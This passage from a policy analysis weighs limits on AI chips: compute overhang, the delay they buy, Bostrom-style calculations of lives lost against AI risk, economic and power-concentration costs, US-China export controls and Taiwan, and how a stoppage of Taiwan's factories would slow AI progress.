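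| Two-year limit, then growth at the old rate | 24 months | 10 months | 34 months |
| Limit kept throughout | 24 months | 21 months | 45 months |
| Limit only from 270 hours | 12 months | 21 months | 33 months |

Releasing the stockpile at once still leaves an overall delay of six months, but cuts the time with the most useful models from ten months to four. Compared with no limit, the world gains 12 early months and loses six late ones. If a late month is worth more than twice as much as an early one, the limit makes things worse.

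Governments can largely avoid the overhang because it depends on how the limit ends. If they held the chips in a compute reserve, they could sell them slowly enough that each developer's compute grew no faster than before. The third row shows this case, in which no late months are lost. A limit on production avoids most of the overhang because it leaves no stockpile and new factories take years to build. Limits on use carry the largest risk because the chips are already installed.

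The jump might also be smaller than in the example. Developers learn from each training run how to manage a larger one, so a company that skips several sizes may waste part of its new compute. The jump could be larger if scarcity had led researchers to look for very efficient methods they would otherwise have ignored. However, leading developers already have strong reasons to look for these, and some methods that help on few chips don't help on many.

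The option in the last row of the table is the most attractive for safety research. It delays dangerous AI by 11 months, nearly as long as the option in the third row, and all of the added time falls in the stage with capable models. But governments would have to notice when models reach a horizon of 270 hours, which is about a year away on METR's trend, and have the limit ready by then.

### Spending a lead

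A country or company that slows down alone can gain only as much time as it is ahead. If the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction f of its old speed while its rival keeps going, the rival catches up after

L ÷ (1 − f) months.

The best American models have been about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones on average. If American developers went at half speed, they would make seven months' progress in the 14 months before China caught up. That would give them seven extra months for safety, the same as if they stopped completely. A single company would gain less time by slowing down alone, because its American competitors are closer behind it than China is.

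Anthropic acknowledged this danger in a June 2026 post, writing that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could make everyone less safe (quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026). A company could keep to its slower pace even after its rivals passed it. Carlsmith points out that it could still share its safety research with the rest of the field, but the companies still racing would go on creating the risk it had hoped to avoid.

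Export controls may make the American lead longer, which is part of Amodei's case for keeping them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But a longer lead is useful for safety only if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions, and a company under pressure from investors may prefer to keep it. Gloor adds that leaders could keep some of their advantage under a compute cap, because they would still have models trained with more compute than the cap allowed anyone else to use.

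Developers could instead agree to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that they pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AGI laboratories should pause development after such a finding. Pausing would be much harder for a company with a valuable new model than supporting the idea in a survey.

Carlsmith argues that each side in the race has reason to hold back if its rival does, and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In his toy model, which uses invented numbers, a country whose rival has held back lowers the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 10 percent by holding back too. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing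 whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so announcing that the rival will certainly cheat can help to start the race. Carlsmith's argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because that government will see no reason to hold back even when its rival does.

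## What a chip limit would cost

The greatest harm from a chip limit could be the deaths that AGI would have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. A limit would also cost chipmakers and their customers a great deal of money, and whoever ran it would gain power over a resource that more and more of the economy uses.

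### A year of deaths against a fall in risk

By Carlsmith's formula, a year's delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 20 percent to 19.4 percent. The reduction needed depends on the starting chance, but is never more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this cost justifies accepting a lot of risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it at once therefore raises life expectancy if

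(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 percent.

That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. If people can also wait while research makes it safer, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is today's risk from AI and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent and 0.07 percent. Suppose that p is 50 percent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it removes nine tenths, the wait is under two years because the work is soon done. If it removes only a fiftieth, the formula recommends building at once, since waiting achieves so little.

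Bostrom's 2.5 percent yearly risk of death is too high for a short delay. He gives everyone the same risk, set so that people have 40 years left to live on average. Applied to the whole world, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The risk is low for most people and rises as they age, so 0.75 percent is the better figure for a delay of a year or two. Bostrom's figure is more realistic for a delay of several decades.

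The table shows how the break-even point depends on what AGI would do and whose interests count. The last column is based on the illustrative assumption that research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumption | Fall in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay, starting from 20% | Risk below which waiting is no longer worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon prevents nearly all deaths | 0.6 points | 3.6% |
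| The same, with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 1.9 points | 11% |
| AGI prevents one death in ten | 0.06 points | 0.4% |
| Existing AI halves the death rate first | 0.3 points | 1.8% |
| Future generations count | 0.08 points | 0.5% |

Delaying AGI does little harm if AGI would prevent few deaths. Bostrom's figure for acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, though it rises to 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good. If new treatments lag behind AGI, for example because clinical trials take years, people who die during the lag would die with or without a delay. But delaying AGI by a year would still make every later treatment arrive a year later, so the lag matters less than one might expect.

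Counting future generations changes the answer because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would only make them wait. The last row uses Carlsmith's guess that civilisation faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk from causes other than AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was nonetheless surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is a reason to worry about who makes the decision.

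Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers reckless. He also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

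In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he treats its standpoint as only one part of a more complex moral view. That seems a fair defence of the calculation, but it means nobody should use the 97 percent figure to decide how much risk is acceptable.

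Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have a complete AGI to study, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before wide use. In one scenario where AGI is five years away, the best policy is to launch it 3.7 years early. A limit on chip production conflicts with this advice because it slows the approach to AGI and may do little once AGI exists. A limit on chip use that begins late fits much better.

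### What existing AI can still deliver

Some of the medical benefits may arrive without AGI, and those from specialised systems are the easiest to protect. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at full speed, those chips could have done less than 10²² operations in that time, so the strictest treaty that MIRI has proposed would have allowed the training without approval.

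Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI will lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most patients. But if people became confident that such treatments were coming, they would expect waiting to do much less harm. For example, he suggests that a 90 percent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years might make it sensible to wait 50 years for AGI.

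Unlike a cap on training, a cap on chips makes the models already used in hospitals and laboratories more expensive to run. It therefore delays some benefits that have nothing to do with AGI.

The cost in lost economic growth can be estimated in a similar way. If AGI raised the world economy's growth rate by one percentage point, a year's delay would leave output about 1 percent lower in every later year than without the delay, which is $1.2 trillion a year at the economy's current size. Nobody knows whether the effect on growth would be that large, or how soon it would begin.

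### The cost of denying one country

Refusing to sell to China has cost American chipmakers little so far. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Total revenue was twice as much as a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers almost anything it withholds from China.

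Companies that make chipmaking machines had a similar experience. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites SemiAnalysis's finding that other customers made up for the sales lost to the controls within a few quarters. Some politicians had warned that the controls would send these companies into a "death spiral". ASML was more exposed than most, since China accounted for 29 percent of its sales in 2023.

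The lost market could matter more if the shortage ends. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), published on an investment site, estimates that market at $70 billion, or about two months of Nvidia's present data-centre revenue. Some of the loss comes from Beijing's preference for Chinese chips, described in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026), so lifting the controls might recover only part of the market.

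Companies in other countries can also lose business. The November 2026 rule sharply cut back a fast-track procedure for chips that approved packaging companies handle, which could hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging firms, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. For Southeast Asia, Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers customers had already ordered, and that banks had put loans for related data centres on hold. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion in 2026, but that figure probably includes smuggling, which the rule was supposed to stop.

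A rule that covers older chips also hurts ordinary electronics, as Morales noted of the November rule. Chinese phone companies used to avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI, but the rule restricts that option. According to an industry source cited in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), Washington will probably license phone chips, but waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. The article adds that nobody has confirmed how many shipments have stopped.

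A narrower rule would spare phones, but companies could evade it more easily, as Huawei did when it obtained processors from TSMC. To catch more disguised AI chips, a government would have to delay more ordinary ones.

### The cost of limiting everyone

A worldwide limit would leave chipmakers without other buyers. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, just over a third of one percent of world output. A complete halt to production would end nearly all of those sales and much of the business of TSMC, the memory makers and the Taiwanese companies that build servers.

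A quota would hurt chipmakers much less, because scarcity raises prices. If a quota halved the number of chips and the price stayed the same, Nvidia would lose about $215 billion a year in revenue. If the price rose by half, it would lose about $108 billion. If the price doubled, its revenue would stay the same and its profits would rise, because it would make half as many chips. People who use computing would then bear most of the cost. If governments resold the chips through a compute reserve, the public would get some of the gain from higher prices.

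The five American companies that own most of the existing chips would also gain, because a limit would make each chip worth more. But they would lose money on data centres they had started building and could no longer fill. That could be a lot of construction, since the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter.

The losses depend heavily on how much warning companies get. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If governments halted production suddenly, Nvidia and its suppliers would dispute who should pay for those orders. A limit that tightened over two or three years would let most of the contracts run out. But a slow limit would give buyers time to stockpile chips, and it may come too late if AGI is close.

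A worldwide limit that applied only to AI chips could benefit ordinary electronics by freeing advanced production lines and scarce memory for phones and personal computers.

### Researchers and poorer countries

Universities, hospitals and start-ups would probably lose computing before the companies closest to AGI did, because those companies could outbid them. The 30 percent rise in rental prices in early 2026 left a researcher on a fixed budget with 23 percent less computing. If the price doubled, the same budget would buy half as much.

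Poorer countries start with very little, since all countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 percent of the world's AI compute. A limit that gave each country a share based on what it already had would preserve that inequality.

Existing controls treat local buyers worse than American ones. The November rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, exempts buyers with American headquarters, so a Brazilian university may have to wait for a licence when an American cloud company in the same city does not.

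Governments could reduce this harm by reserving part of a quota for research and for countries with few chips, but officials would then also have to decide who deserves the reserved chips. Better algorithms would help too, because they let researchers do more with the same computing power.

### Who controls the chips

A government that allocates scarce chips can reward its allies and punish its critics. If it also inspects how the chips are used, it may learn a lot about companies, scientists and political opponents. The United States already uses its control over chip sales to bargain, as when it let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

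AI chips are general-purpose tools, and nobody has found a technical way to detect only their dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's work private. Supporters of control often compare the chips to uranium, which governments have restricted for decades. But an inspector can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could concentrate power. Its enforcers might build a strong control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. A national security exemption could move AI from companies to armed forces, reducing public oversight and raising the risk that someone would use AI to seize power. A temporary limit might also become permanent, because officials could always find a reason to extend it. The people in charge would rarely be very old or very sick, so they would have less reason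 than many others to end the delay.

This danger can outweigh the lives lost to delay. If a control system adds one percentage point to the chance of permanent dictatorship, and permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, the delay must lower the risk from AI by a further point to compensate. That is more than the 0.6 points needed to make up for the lives lost in a year of delay. The one-point figure is invented, and there is no good way to measure the real one. Much of the danger might also come from creating the system at all, in which case a short limit would be nearly as dangerous as a long one.

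Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, propose safeguards that would exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, protect users' privacy, require regular reviews of the rules and give the people affected procedural protections. Governments could also set an expiry date for the rules and sell chips by public auction. Auctions would leave officials less room for favouritism, but the richest companies would win most of them. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would check each other. That might prevent either from cheating the other, but it would do little to protect citizens whom both governments wanted to control.

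The exemption for small users would be hard to keep, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved. Inspections that began in a few hundred data centres could spread to ordinary offices.

People who want a limit can reply that an unrestricted race concentrates power too. The five largest owners increased their share of the world's AI compute in 2024 and 2025, when no worldwide limit existed. If AI can replace most workers and soldiers, whoever controls it will need far less cooperation from everyone else. Unelected company executives would hold that power, and a government that took over the leading company could hold even more. A delay would at least give legislatures a chance to decide who may control such systems.

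That reply is strongest if the law binds governments and their armed forces as well as companies. A limit that exempted the government running it would combine both dangers, since that government would control everyone else's chips and also have the most capable AI.

A halt in chip production needs the least surveillance, with inspectors only at the chip factories, but it is also the most expensive design because the industry loses most of its sales. Supervised use preserves more of the sales and the benefits, but requires inspectors inside data centres for as long as it lasts. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to slow down voluntarily until its lead is gone. This requires no new authority and ends by itself, but at present it would gain only a few months.

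## How chip restrictions change relations among the United States, China and Taiwan

China has responded to American chip controls mainly by restricting minerals that American and European factories need. The controls may make an attack on Taiwan slightly more tempting, because a war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China less if they no longer supplied it. Some people still see the controls as the United States' best means of persuading China to join it in slowing AI development.

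### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip factories protect the island from attack. China would hesitate to attack because its own industries need Taiwanese chips, and other countries, above all the United States, would help defend Taiwan because they need the chips too.

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write that the threat of American intervention and Beijing's hope that the Taiwanese would eventually accept a political settlement have also kept the peace. They think both have weakened, because Taiwan's public increasingly rejects unification, China's armed forces have grown quickly, and many people doubt that Washington would risk a war. If they are right, Taiwan relies on its chips for protection more than it used to.

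The controls reduce, but do not eliminate, what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production. Most new AI chips now go to the United States, and TSMC needs American licences to make advanced chips for many Chinese designers. But China's electronics factories still buy many Taiwanese chips that the rules allow, and a war in the Taiwan Strait would also disrupt much of China's other trade.

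China was already working to reduce its stake in Taiwan's chip industry before 2022 by making more of its own chips, and according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the controls "turbocharged" that effort. As China makes more of its own chips, Taiwan's chip industry gives the island less protection.

TSMC's new plants in Arizona give Americans less reason to defend Taiwan, since they would lose fewer chips in an attack, but the plants also give China less reason to attack if its aim is to slow American AI. Neither effect is large yet, because the plants still depend on Taiwan for packaging and research. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

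### Whether the shield has become a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that dependence on Taiwan could turn from the island's greatest asset into a liability. America's lead in AI rests largely on Taiwanese chips, and Washington uses its control over those chips to slow China down. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they could try to slow American progress in return by cutting off Taiwan's exports. Taking the island would do this and also achieve unification.

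If this argument is right, China would do better to act before the Arizona plants can work without Taiwan. Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Late that year, the Communist Party will hold a congress that may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

The opposing view is that Beijing's decision whether to attack Taiwan depends on sovereignty, the chance of winning and the economic damage, and that AI chips barely matter. The party has staked its legitimacy on unification and would want Taiwan even if the island made no chips. It would not start a war it expected to lose just to cut off chips to U.S. companies such as OpenAI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept much of this. They call politics the primary factor and list reasons for Xi to wait: a weak economy, corruption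 scandals in the armed forces, and troops with little combat experience. They also think Beijing may consider the talk of AGI overblown.

The disagreement is over how much AI adds to China's long-standing motive to take Taiwan, and the evidence so far suggests that it has added little. China's leaders set 2027 as a goal for military modernisation in 2020, two years before the chip controls. Since 2025 Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the American AI chips that Washington would let them have, which suggests that it does not think such chips are worth a war. When the United States restricted Chinese designers' access to TSMC in November 2026, China protested but kept its trade concessions in place.

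This evidence does not refute Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who warn about what Beijing would do if it thought it was falling irrevocably behind. Few outsiders can know how close its leaders are to thinking that. The evidence covers a period when Chinese models trailed American ones by months, and it may be of little use for predicting how Beijing would act if the gap were growing fast.

An attack would also have to come early enough to change who reaches AGI first. It would stop new chips from leaving Taiwan, but American companies would keep the ones they had. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, those chips may be enough to reach AGI. The motive to attack is stronger if AGI is several years away and needs much more computing power than exists today.

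Denying chips to China gives it a reason to slow the United States, while a limit on both countries removes most of that reason because neither is gaining a lead. But a worldwide halt to AI chip production would make Taiwan less important to its defenders, who would depend on it mainly for the chips in phones, cars and other ordinary products.

### China's retaliation

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. |
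| 4 April 2025 | China starts requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. |
| September 2025 | The United States extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies (the Affiliates Rule). |
| 9 October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth licensing. |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree to a truce in South Korea. |
| September 2026 | They extend the truce to 10 January 2027. |
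| 16 November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to chips and Chinese designers' use of foreign factories. |
| 24 November 2026 | China keeps its gallium, germanium and antimony ban suspended for another two months. |

Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, among other things, and China refines most of the world's supply. The shortages that followed the April 2025 rule threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani (2026) in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. The rule was also a problem for the American armed forces, because all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, as Triolo writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. He expects other sources of supply to take years to develop and doubts that China will ever license exports for American military use.

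Triolo presents China's rare-earth rules as a response to American technology controls. That explanation fits the October expansion, which came less than two weeks after the Affiliates Rule, better than it fits the April rule, which came two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs. China had several grievances at once, and it would probably have developed its rare-earth controls even if the United States had not restricted AI chips.

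The October truce was mainly an exchange in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing paused the wider rare-earth restrictions, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). Trump also lowered tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans again and to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In November 2025 China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year.

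The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Trump won the truce without offering China AI chips, then agreed six weeks later to let Nvidia sell it the H200 and apparently got nothing from China in return. Burnham (2025), in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, attributes the decision to a growing fear in Washington of a trade dispute. He may be right, but Nvidia's hard lobbying and the quarter of the revenue that the US government was to receive could also explain it.

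According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), the truce is also supported by an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. The November 2026 rule strained this bargain. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

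The measures have been mild so far. China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony from 27 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The new date falls 17 days after the truce expires, so Beijing will soon be able to reconsider. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes Beijing as waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, the Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

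China also retaliates by delivering slowly on its promises. More than a year into the truce, its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted there, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil their promises all at once. Holding something back lets them respond if Washington gets tougher.

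It is unclear how long China's economic leverage over the United States will last. Triolo expects rare earths to constrain American policy for a decade, whereas Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's leverage may diminish. For now, that leverage makes it harder to sustain a strict policy of denying China AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a muddle as the most likely outcome, partly because worry about retaliation keeps Washington from committing fully to tight controls.

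### Who bears the cost among America's partners

The United States cannot keep chipmaking technology from China by itself, so it asks its partners to give up sales too. According to Triolo, it brought Taiwan into the controls through American rules that apply abroad, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea through restrictions on end uses and on what American staff may do.

The Netherlands has had the most public dispute. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American blacklist. The Affiliates Rule would have extended the blacklist to Nexperia, and at almost the same time the Dutch government took control of the company, citing bad management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. The dispute did not involve AI chips. Triolo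 blames the Affiliates Rule for the dispute, though the Dutch government's decision also helped provoke China.

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 under American pressure, though China was a large market for the Dutch company ASML. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have lost Chinese buyers for their high-bandwidth memory. They also run memory plants in China that need American permission for new equipment, so a rule meant to slow Chinese companies can leave these plants out of date.

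Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found that the controls also impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they protect. But Washington alone decides when to relax the rules. Trump allowed the H200 sales, for example, while the Dutch were still refusing to sell China advanced machines. Partners have little reason to give up their own sales for a restriction they suspect Washington will trade away.

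Taiwan may have the most to lose from chip restrictions. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts it first among the friendly economies that would suffer if the United States tried to separate its chip industry from China's. Taiwan's government is under pressure to adopt American rules, but nobody has settled how closely it must follow them. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, examines what "alignment" on export controls requires under the U.S.-Taiwan trade agreement.

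Taiwan also faces a risk that no other partner does, because China and the United States discuss its future in the same meetings as chips and trade. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that China had already made gains on both the American position on Taiwan and the technology embargo. A deal to slow AI would need large concessions from both sides. Beijing would highly value weaker American support for Taiwan, but that concession would make the deal more dangerous for the Taiwanese, whose factories had made it possible.

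### Trading the controls for a mutual slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib propose using the threat of "throttling" to get a pacing agreement. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to throttle China if it refuses a mutual deal. Their earlier *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) also argued for collaboration rather than a race, but did not include this threat.

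China might refuse an agreement to slow AI development because it would preserve the American lead. Suppose the best Chinese models are seven months behind the best American ones and both countries agree to go at half speed. China would then need 14 months to reach the point where the United States is today, twice as long as before, and couldn't close the gap without breaking the agreement. If AI decides military power, China would also be agreeing to remain militarily weaker than the United States.

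China will refuse a shared limit if refusing gives it a good chance of catching up. A threat to throttle its AI development makes the limit look better, because refusing would then mean falling further behind. The obvious tools are the restrictions Washington already places on chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. Rhodium Group's scenarios indicate roughly how much stricter enforcement could do. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, first if Washington allows the sale of access and then if it strictly enforces restrictions. The last column converts the difference into time, assuming that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

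| Year and assumption | American advantage if Washington sells access | American advantage under strict enforcement | Extra Chinese lag in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 7 months |
| 2030, China's chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 16 months |
| 2030, China's chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 7 months |

An extra lag of 7 to 16 months is worth bargaining over, but it would not stop China from competing. The lag in models would probably be shorter, as it has been so far. By 2030, the strength of the threat of chip restrictions depends mostly on how well Chinese chip factories do, which Washington can only partly influence. If Beijing expects them to do well, it has a reason to delay a deal.

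The United States would also have to pair the threat with an offer. At a minimum, it would have to lift the chip restrictions and slow its own AI development. To address China's concern about being left in second place, it would probably have to accept a shared limit on AI capability, stop there and wait for China to catch up. Plan A includes something like this, and Friedman expects Washington to reject it.

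Critics of using chips as leverage reply that a deal needs trust as well, and that years of denying China chips have destroyed it. The Biden administration did not impose the controls to obtain a mutual pause, and no American rule since has offered China more chips in return for slowing down. Beijing has therefore had little reason to think that slowing down would get the controls eased. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing AI development and, in the same essay, for tighter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

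In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, other Chinese experts go further and describe both sides of the American debate about slowing down AI as ways to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print this, but the suspicion also appears in private conversation. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer recalls mentioning to a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and the Soviets had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

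American hawks have a different reason for combining controls with pacing. As Rhodium Group summarises their argument, the United States can accept slowing its own AI only if something also slows China's. That makes sense if no deal is possible. But if American restraint depends on the controls, Washington cannot offer to lift them in a deal. People who want a mutual slowdown have to decide whether to use the controls to slow China or to bargain with it.

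The 2025 truce suggests that the American and Chinese governments can make a bargain without much trust. Each suspended measures that hurt the other, could see whether the other had kept its word, and could quickly restore its own measures. The bargain has lasted more than a year, despite slow Chinese shipments and a new American rule. Compliance with an agreement to slow AI would be much harder to check than magnet deliveries, because customs records don't show what a data centre is training.

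Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it could deliver the relief it promised. If the AI Overwatch Act passed, Congress could block chip sales that a president had agreed to.

For now, neither Trump nor Xi is asking for such a deal. Both rejected a slowdown before their September meeting, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Their meetings in 2026 produced an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments use their AI talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. These steps are small, but they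 would not require either side to give up chips or minerals.

### Threatening each other's AI projects

States might also restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025 called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country rushed to build superintelligence, a rival that feared the result could disrupt the project, at first by hacking it and as a last resort by attacking its data centres. Each government would know that the other could do this, so neither would try to get far ahead.

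Sabotage meant to prevent a war could start one. A false alarm could trigger an attack, as with Plan A's threat to destroy hardware. The victim might not know who had attacked or whether more attacks were coming, and might retaliate against something more valuable than a data centre. Such mistakes would be very dangerous because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

Taiwan makes this kind of deterrence even more dangerous. The United States can slow Chinese AI without violence by withholding chips, but China has no equally direct nonviolent way to slow American AI. It can withhold minerals, which hurts many industries and affects AI only indirectly, or it can use force. A blockade of Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips without attacking American soil, as bombing data centres in Texas or Virginia would. Beijing might therefore see a blockade as the more limited step,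 but Washington could easily see it as the start of a war over Taiwan.

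## What would happen to AI if Taiwan's factories stopped

A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could cut the supply of AI chips far more than any government has tried to. A year-long stoppage of Taiwan's factories would probably delay AI by between a few months and a little over a year. Losing the factories altogether might delay it by two to five years, unless developers can reach AGI with the chips they already have. These estimates show how much AI progress depends on Taiwan. They are not an argument for causing a stoppage, since a war could kill huge numbers of people and even a bloodless blockade would damage most of the world's economies.

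### Stock and flow

A stoppage ends most of the flow of new chips but leaves the stock of installed ones running. Suppose that the world's AI compute would have doubled every year and production stops completely. Three years later the stock would have been eight times as large, so developers have at most one eighth of the compute they would have had. In general the share is

(w ÷ G)^t

where G is the factor by which the stock would have grown each year, w is the fraction of chips that survive each year and t is the number of years. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, the share after three years falls from 12.5 percent to 9 percent.

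Nobody knows the real failure rate of AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe the chips' life cycle as typically only a few years, while Epoch AI expects several years and notes that the exact figure is controversial. However, if the stock reaches the projected 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, buyers will have acquired almost nine tenths of it within the previous two years, so few chips should wear out early in a stoppage.

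The stock of AI chips is more than doubling each year. Epoch AI reports 2.5-fold annual growth in new chips, not in the total. If buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that growth continues, they would add about 82 million in 2027, 206 million in 2028 and 516 million in 2029. The total would be about 857 million at the end of 2029. If production stopped completely at the end of 2026, developers would have a sixteenth of that.

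*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent, and nearly all of that work happens in Taiwan. A reasonable guess is therefore that a tenth of production would survive. The table does not account for chips that fail.

| Compute left, as a share of the trend | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
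| Stock would have doubled yearly, no production | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Current growth, no production | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| Current growth, a tenth of 2026 production continues | 42% | 17% | 7% |
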